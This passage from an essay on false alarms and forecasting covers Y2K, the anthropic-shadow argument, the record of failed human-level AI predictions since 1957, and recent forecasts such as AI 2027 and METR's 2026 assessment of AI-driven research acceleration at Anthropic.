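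Some failures also went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's Y2K committee, said there had been more problems abroad than the press knew about because people were embarrassed. In surveys before the New Year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, almost all of them unknown to the public. This evidence supports both sides, because the bug was common but companies could usually fix it before anyone noticed. The repairs didn't catch everything. An American spy satellite stopped working for a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*.

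When Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, programmers gave more specific evidence. One reader who had worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s had found faults that would have affected a pathology service with millions of patients. Quiggin accepted that the repairs had succeeded in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, but he still thought it absurd that people had checked microwave ovens.

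The two sides of the Y2K debate agree on more than they seem to. In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) compares the repairs to fire insurance, but he also blames the media for the stories about falling planes and says the real risk was date errors in business systems. Y2K therefore involved two warnings. The warning that technological society would collapse was a false alarm, since places that did little to prevent it were fine. The warning about old business software was largely correct, and repairs averted much of the harm, though nobody has properly measured how much.

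After almost any false alarm, people can claim that preparation averted the harm. Quiggin notes that an official who advised waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while one who advised repairs could credit them if nothing went wrong. Y2K is unusual because the claim can be checked against Italy and the small businesses, which prepared less. The warnings about nuclear war allow no such comparison, because we can't observe what would have happened if governments had ignored them.

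Those warnings may have helped prevent the war, in which case Schell's book was useful and shouldn't count as a false alarm. This defense doesn't work for Morgenthau, because he claimed that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, and that claim would be wrong even if his warning had helped prevent one.

### Extinction leaves nobody to record it

Cold Button Issues' *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that failed predictions of the end of the world should reassure nobody, because if a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it to a list like Mueller's.

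The argument comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. The title refers to the part of possible history that nobody could observe, because the events in it would have prevented observers from existing. Suppose that a catastrophe had probability P of happening during some past period, and that humanity had probability Q of surviving it. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is

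PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). The chance that survivors find one in their past is then 1/11, or 9%. If they judged the risk by how often such catastrophes had happened before, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If Q were zero, they would find none, however great the risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They criticise physicists who argued that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of natural collisions at higher energies.

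Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is evidence that the risk was low. If 1,000 planets each face a 10% risk of extinction per decade and another 1,000 each face a 0.1% risk, people will still be alive after eight decades on about 430 of the first group and 992 of the second. Someone on a surviving planet who doesn't know which group it belongs to should lower their estimate of the chance that it is a high-risk planet from 50% to 30%. The estimate falls because fewer high-risk planets have survivors, even though every survivor sees a past without extinction.

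Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She would have existed even if life on Earth had ended, so the survival argument doesn't apply to her, and she can treat the Earth's long history as evidence of low risk. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, even though he couldn't have observed a history in which human life had ended.

The figure of 5.5 compares a known risk with the number of catastrophes that survivors should expect to find. Forecasters instead need to estimate an unknown risk from the catastrophes they have found. Thomas illustrates the difference with a coin tossed near a dog that sometimes barks when it lands heads. If the dog stays silent, there were probably fewer heads than usual. But someone who has counted 40 heads in 100 tosses should estimate the chance of heads at about 40%, whether or not the dog barked.

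A small anthropic shadow may remain. Readers discussing *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a post recommending Thomas's paper, considered a yearly risk that is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one safe year, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that it is 50% to 36%. One reader found that if there are two such planets, and each person reasons as if drawn at random from everyone who ever lives on either, the chance falls only to 38.5%. A much larger effect would require people to compare themselves only with others at the same stage of history, and nobody in the discussion defended doing so.

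Thomas's argument is convincing, so failed extinction warnings count the same as other failed warnings, and the table of 10% warnings applies to them too. Most of the forecasts on Mueller's list don't raise the problem, because a gas war in the 1930s or a famine in the 1970s would have left many people alive to record it.

Survival is evidence only about dangers that were present at the time. Eight decades without a nuclear war should lower a person's estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons. But someone who thinks AI will bring a 10% risk of extinction in the decade after 2026 and someone who sees no risk would both have expected the previous eight decades to pass without an AI catastrophe, so those decades don't favor either view.

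## The AI dates of 1957 to 2012 as a set of false alarms

Warnings about gas and famine bear only indirectly on AI, but there is also a record of predictions about AI itself. One database lists 95 dates for human-level AI that AI researchers and others published between 1957 and 2012. Fewer than half of those dates have passed, and many of the forecasters knew each other or made the same assumptions. The failures therefore probably count against the next prediction about as much as two to eight independent failures would.

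### What the early forecasters said

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He also predicted that most psychological theories would by then take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. He said that machines would come to handle every kind of problem that people do, but he dated this only to "a visible future".

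Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, looked up many of the famous ones in their original context. The main claims are these:

| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Chess champion and three other feats | 1967 | Firm, but about narrow tasks |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Machines handle the full range of human problems | None | Undated |
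| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Firm |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines surpass general human intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Hedged ("may") |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines take over the hardest scientific problems | 1978 | A guess |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | A machine far surpasses any human intellect | 2000 | "More probable than not" |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Firm, but no year |
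| 1970 | *Life* magazine, quoting Minsky | A machine has average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Minsky denied saying it |

People often date Simon's 1960 prediction to 1965. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them, so the forecast was still wrong, because machines in 1980 could not do all the work that a man could do.

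In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange about Simon's 1957 lecture, Simon called the lecture's predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. A computer had beaten the world chess champion the year before, 30 years later than he had predicted. His chess prediction was still a false alarm because he got the date wrong, but he was right that a computer could do it.

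Hedged claims should count for less when they fail. If "more probable than not" meant 60% and the base rate was 10%, the failure of Good's 1965 forecast multiplies the odds that he was a sound forecaster by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. A failed 90% forecast would multiply them by 0.11. Good also kept changing his date. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. His forecasts are revisions of one opinion, so they shouldn't count as separate failures.

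The *Life* quotation is probably unreliable. The article's author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later said he had thought at the time that AI might take anywhere from four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981. Minsky also recalled telling a film-maker that computers would speak clearly by 2001 but probably wouldn't understand what they were saying. Neither recollection settles what he believed in 1970, because people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were.

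If that quotation is excluded, the table contains no prediction of human-level AI within ten years. Simon's ten-year predictions were about chess, theorems, music and psychology, and the forecasts of general intelligence were for at least 16 years ahead. The table is therefore weaker evidence against a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 or 2030 than it first appears, because people who predict something within ten years may rely on different kinds of evidence from people who predict it within twenty.

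### What most researchers expected in 1972

Famous quotations are a poor guide to what a whole field believed. A better one is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI, which Donald Michie published in 1973. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

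Most respondents therefore gave no short forecast, and the largest group, which expected more than 50 years, was right, since 50 years from the poll was 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The forecasts of 20 to 50 years have since failed too, which brings the share of wrong answers nearer to 60%.

The poll has weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about its methods, and it isn't clear that he ran it himself. The poll seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 years had to pick one or the other. Nobody seems to have asked respondents how confident they were. Still, 63 people answered this question, while Grace counted only eleven other pre-1980 predictions in the main database of AI forecasts.

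People who publish forecasts also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of similar groups and finds a gap of roughly a decade, though only about half of the surveys gave later dates than expected. Someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to say so publicly. A list of public predictions therefore has too many early dates, and too many failures, to represent what experts believed.

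### The database of 95 predictions

The most cited study of the record is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had searched the literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the 50% year if the forecaster gave probabilities, and the median expert's answer for a survey.

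Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The pair found little support for this, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated chose a date within five years of their expected death. They found more support for the second joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

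Repeatedly predicting that AI is 20 years away isn't necessarily bad reasoning. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 50%, and will say the same a decade later if it still hasn't arrived. This is reasonable only if she learned nothing during that decade about whether 3.4% was right.

Two other findings that Armstrong and Sotala reported are unreliable. They found that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. If these findings held, they would suggest that expertise adds nothing and that newer forecasters repeat old mistakes.

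Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they used to identify experts apparently recorded how each person reached the prediction. Its label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong reclassified the forecasters, 54% of predictions by people working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups appear to differ, though each contains few predictions.

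AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different problem with the resemblance to past failures. Short predictions fail sooner, so they will be overrepresented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed, and three of those six are ten-year predictions, which make up only a third of the full set. If the failures and the full set look alike, later forecasters must have predicted shorter waits than earlier ones, which we wouldn't expect if everyone were repeating the same habit.

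The same analysis contains better evidence for a common habit. When AI Impacts directly compared predictions made before and after 2000, the two groups were for similar distances into the future, and chance could easily explain the differences. AI Impacts accepts that this similarity counts somewhat against the later forecasters if they used the same methods as the earlier ones. But the six statements from before 1980 that remain in its cleaned version of the database all fell below the full set's median of 30 years ahead. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the first forecasters were probably more optimistic than their successors.

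### A small circle of forecasters

AI Impacts cut the database from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and multiple predictions by one person within ten years. Muehlhauser then sorted the remaining predictions by who had made them. Of the 65, 46 (about 70%) came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

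The futurists talked on the same mailing lists or corresponded with people who did. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included a historian and a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, but they answered much the same questions at about the same time. The collectors may also have searched mostly among people they knew. They worked for an organisation whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the 1990s futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the organisation had created. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors from the machine learning community would have found quite different forecasts.

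The database contains only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. According to Muehlhauser, most AI researchers had realised by the early to mid-1970s how hard the problem was, and few discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human thought.

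Investors became excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks their excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Older researchers tried to calm them down, and at a 1984 panel introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse in support they feared would follow if the field promised too much again.

Contrary to its image, the field has therefore not promised human-level AI every year since the 1950s. Researchers noticed their early failures and became more cautious. The early failures are also less relevant to later forecasters, who knew about them and could correct for them. But forecasters who still published a near date despite those failures may have been more optimistic than the colleagues who said nothing.

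### How many independent failures

This overlap reduces the effective number of forecasts to n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of forecasts and r is the correlation between forecasters' errors. 95 forecasts carry as much information as about 9 independent ones if r is 0.1, and about 2 if r is 0.5.

Even these figures are upper limits on the number of failures, because a forecast can't fail until its date has passed. Only 15 of the 95 had failed by 2012. More have failed since, but the median date in the database is 2030, so no more than 47 can have failed by the end of 2026.

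| Forecasts counted | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 95 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 47 (the most that can have failed by 2026) | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 15 (failed by 2012) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The choice of r matters more than the length of the list. Nobody has measured r for these forecasters, most of whom made only one or two predictions, but it is probably high because they were all predicting the same event. Suppose 15 sound forecasters each give AI an even chance of arriving by 1990. Half the time it won't arrive by then, and all 15 will be wrong together. If each had given an even chance to a different, unrelated event, all 15 would be wrong about once in 33,000 times.

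The listener's formula from the worked example would give a new forecaster a 10% chance of being sound with 8.4 effective failures, and 26% with 1.9, if she came from the same population as the earlier forecasters and every past failure came from an unsound one. The 26% figure seems closer to the truth, because few people made the early forecasts and they had much in common. Neither figure allows for the possibility that she is different from them.

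### Mistakes the early forecasters shared

Many early AI scientists treated chess as a measure of general intelligence, so progress at chess made them think they were making progress on everything else. According to a 1983 history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought, but somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional.

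They also expected to learn fairly quickly how people think, which would have given them something to copy. They had seen programs succeed on small problems and assumed the same methods would work on large ones. But the number of possibilities a program has to search can grow much faster than the size of the problem, so a method that works on a small problem may be useless on a large one.

Some forecasters badly underestimated how much computing power AI would need. In 1961 Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

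People could have spotted these mistakes at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, and in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40. The librarian Mortimer Taube also attacked AI in 1961. He was right to doubt that it would arrive soon, but Muehlhauser found his arguments unpersuasive.

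A listener can check whether a new forecaster makes any of these mistakes, but other causes of error are harder to rule out and could affect forecasters in any decade. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts predict best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone predicting AI in 20 years gets no such feedback. Conversable Economist suggests that the most imaginative experts may be so excited by progress that they underrate the remaining difficulties.

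Extrapolating computer power, as Moravec and Waltz did, may also be a flawed method. Armstrong and Sotala call progress of this kind "grind", meaning that enough money and work will reliably produce it, and contrast it with progress that needs a new insight. They object that a forecaster who extrapolates grind has to show that no further insight is necessary, and many don't try. But they don't object to models as such. Armstrong reports in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, his summary of a later paper with Sotala and a third colleague, that models are better than expert judgement. That is a reason to trust a forecaster more if she has replaced intuition with a model, provided that the model doesn't simply assume that no further insight is necessary.

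### Seventy years without human-level AI

Researchers worked on human-level AI for decades without achieving it. This is evidence about how hard the problem is, and would be even if nobody had ever predicted a date.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, works out how strong this evidence is. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College conference usually taken as the start of AI research. This person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that it hasn't yet produced a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. In the simplest version, each year is an attempt with the same unknown chance of success.

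If the person starts with a uniform prior, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(n + 2), the same formula as for the nine failed forecasters but with years in place of people. After 64 failed years, from 1957 to 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it implies that the Dartmouth scientists should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. These chances are absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

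Davidson therefore starts with a lower chance. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, then in his preferred version the chance after n failed years is

1 / (N + n)

He favours an N between 100 and 1,000, based on comparisons he regards as weak, including how long other ambitious technologies took and how often inventions have transformed work. The table, calculated from his formula, shows how much 64 years of failure should lower the chance of success in the next 16 years.

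| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance in 16 years after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures should greatly change the forecast only of someone who expected quick success. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is "not strong evidence" for a low chance of success by 2036. Anyone who puts that chance below about 5% must be relying mainly on a prior belief that AI would be extremely hard.

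As with the nine forecasters, a starting estimate held with more confidence falls more slowly. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's model, gives the example of someone who starts with an annual chance of 1/100. After 100 years without success, she should lower it to 1/200 if her starting estimate carried the weight of one imaginary success, but only to 1/110 if it carried the weight of ten.

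Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960, and with far more powerful computers. When Davidson counted growth in research effort or computing power instead of years, the chance of success by 2036 was two to four times as high, because he expected both to grow quickly. His central estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It combines the three methods and allows a 10% initial chance that such AI is impossible.

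These figures deliberately leave out evidence about what AI systems can do, so they are a starting point, not a forecast for 2026. In the terms of the worked example, they help set the base rate. The failed predictions of Simon, Good and Minsky instead affect the chance that the next forecaster is sound.

People who say that AI experts have been wrong for 70 years often count the same evidence twice, once because AI did not arrive and again because the forecast failed. When 1980 passed without a machine that could do any human job, a listener learned that AI was harder than some people had thought and should have lowered his base rate accordingly. Simon's missed deadline adds evidence only about the reliability of Simon and people who reason as he did.

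## The AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 and the discount they deserve

The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. It publishes its methods and grades its own predictions, so it is a good test of whether today's forecasters reason as Simon did. It has also moved its dates both earlier and later, and people were calling its first forecast a failure well before 2027.

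### A scenario with a date in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop over the next few years. In its scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and is far beyond human ability by the end of that year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the text to make it livelier, also made one of the main arguments against discounting failed warnings, the story of the doctor and the experimental drug.

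In November 2025 the authors added a note to AI 2027 saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2029, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that 2027 will end without the AI. A reader who takes the title as a promise will count that outcome as a serious failure, although the forecaster expected it. The authors bear some responsibility for that misreading, because they chose the title and it reaches more people than the note.

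### Dates that moved later and then earlier

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, quotes two White House officials. David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do whatever people can. Most of the AI safety experts interviewed said they expected AGI slightly later than they had a year earlier.

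*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from the same period, accused forecasters of repeatedly postponing their dates, because "AI 2027" had really meant 2028 and had now become 2029. The median date on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033 within the year. The post compared this to Elon Musk's predictions, over about seven years, that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within a year or so.

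Musk's deadlines had passed, but *AI 2027* was not yet a false alarm because 2027 hadn't arrived. Revisions can reveal a bad forecaster even before the deadline. If she expects that next year she will lower her probability of AI by 2030, she should lower it now, so her revisions to that probability should average out to zero over time. Somebody who keeps revising in the same direction is probably ignoring something.

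Kokotajlo's team then moved its dates the other way. The table lists median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

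In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change. One was a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a programming task can take a person before AI usually fails at it. Kokotajlo had thought this time was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four.

He also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the reduction brought his date forward by about six months. Roughly a third of his revision therefore came from a change of opinion, which outsiders can't check the way they can check a measurement.

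### Grades for the first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025, and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August.

If progress runs at 65% of the predicted speed, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, because the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32 and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Simon predicted that progress in chess would take ten years and it took 40, which is 25% of the predicted speed.

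The forecasters graded themselves at 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction and 75–84% when they averaged over individual predictions. They chose the less flattering figure. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the actual figure reached about $20 billion. Progress on the length of programming tasks was 1.04 times as fast as their original model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

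These grades are good evidence that the team can forecast a year ahead with moderate accuracy. They provide little evidence about the part of the scenario that alarmed people, in which AI speeds up its own development, because almost none of that was due to happen in 2025.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the evidence that moved the team most. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them.

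The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger.

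METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. The table shows how much this result depends on the inputs. Its calculation multiplies the increase over the old rate by AI's share.

| Overall speed of progress (old rate = 1) | Speed due to AI if its share is 80% | Speed due to AI if its share is 50% |
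|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

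software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the extra progress (measured in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. This argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, though, and someone would have to see its research budget to test it.

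Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues, by contrast, that AI would have to speed up researchers by a surprisingly large factor to double overall progress. If better algorithms supplied half of the old progress and training compute supplied the rest, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, labour has to rise ninefold, the square of three. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find. In an emoji vote on Slack, Anthropic's employees said AI made them about 12 times as fast, but METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

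### A forecast that was too slow

Lifland and colleagues had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, their model implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. If METR is right, their forecasts were too slow, though critics had accused them of the opposite error.

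The 4% should also make people more cautious about the new estimate. Raising a probability from 4% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24, and a report with a range of 1.3 to 3 is probably weaker than that on its own. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable if they had never trusted it very much. But they produced one of their new forecasts, with a median of February 2027, by running the same model and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, which come from the model's unlikely tail.

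The forecasters' simpler methods don't have this problem. Extending several recent trends in a straight line or at a constant growth rate gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Other forecasters had also expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is correct, AI's effect would be about what Greenblatt expected, so the size of the surprise depends on which benchmark analysis is right.

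### What readers can inspect and what they must trust

Anyone can read the original scenario, check the spreadsheet of graded predictions, and change the settings of the AI Futures Project's model on its website. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers another check. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The analysis dates from April, before METR's investigation, and didn't depend on confidential data from Anthropic.

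Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, says the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Outsiders can therefore check much of the evidence that progress has sped up but very little of the evidence that AI is the cause.

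Readers have some grounds for trusting METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and kept control of its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) had found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, so METR is willing to criticise the company. METR's staff had also expected a smaller speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one this large because they expected to.

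There are also reasons for doubt. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. METR also relied on Anthropic's records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, so its independence wouldn't help much if the records were misleading.

Anthropic could benefit from seeming close to building something extraordinary, but if it were trying to exaggerate, it would have rounded its estimate of the acceleration up to a factor of two. According to Brinsa, its public report in August put the acceleration below two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

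Surveys of employees are weaker evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used an Anthropic survey in which staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. An experiment by METR had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median estimate was that AI made people 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, so the wording of the question alone can change the answer by a factor of about two.

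### The charge of crying wolf

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says he thinks forecasts of AGI within two or three years were badly wrong. Like the journalist Kevin Roose, he worries about a cry-wolf effect, in which people may not listen when AGI does come. He also blames the forecasters for making AI companies richer and for convincing the American government that it had to control the technology. He is still concerned about AI, and says that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

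In 2025, Marcus based his doubts on AI's weaknesses at the time and wrote that nobody should expect developers to fix them all within 24 to 36 months. That period ends in 2027 or 2028, so his prediction is still open too. He also saw no sign that AI could compete with human scientists outside menial work such as completing lines of code, but METR's findings count against that.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suspects that companies issue frightening forecasts to advertise their products, or to win regulations that burden their rivals. He mentions Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years and Musk's prediction of a man on Mars. We can infer little about Kokotajlo from these examples, because he forecasts something different and sells no AI. The charge of self-interest fits Anthropic better. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match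 Nobel prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that is now very close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports this forecast and is sceptical of it.

Some people who want more work on AI safety share the concern about credibility. One reader who replied to the post about the AI bubble agreed that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, overestimate how close AGI is and will lose some credibility. But the same reader thought a 10% chance of AGI this decade would be enough to justify their work. Another objected that the money might do more good elsewhere, for example on nuclear disarmament, which is the cost-loss argument with other good causes as the cost.

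Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI would demand a great deal of work even if it were up to 30 years away. They are right that a missed date in 2027 wouldn't refute a warning about 2045. But advocates who use a short forecast to create urgency can't then say the date never mattered.

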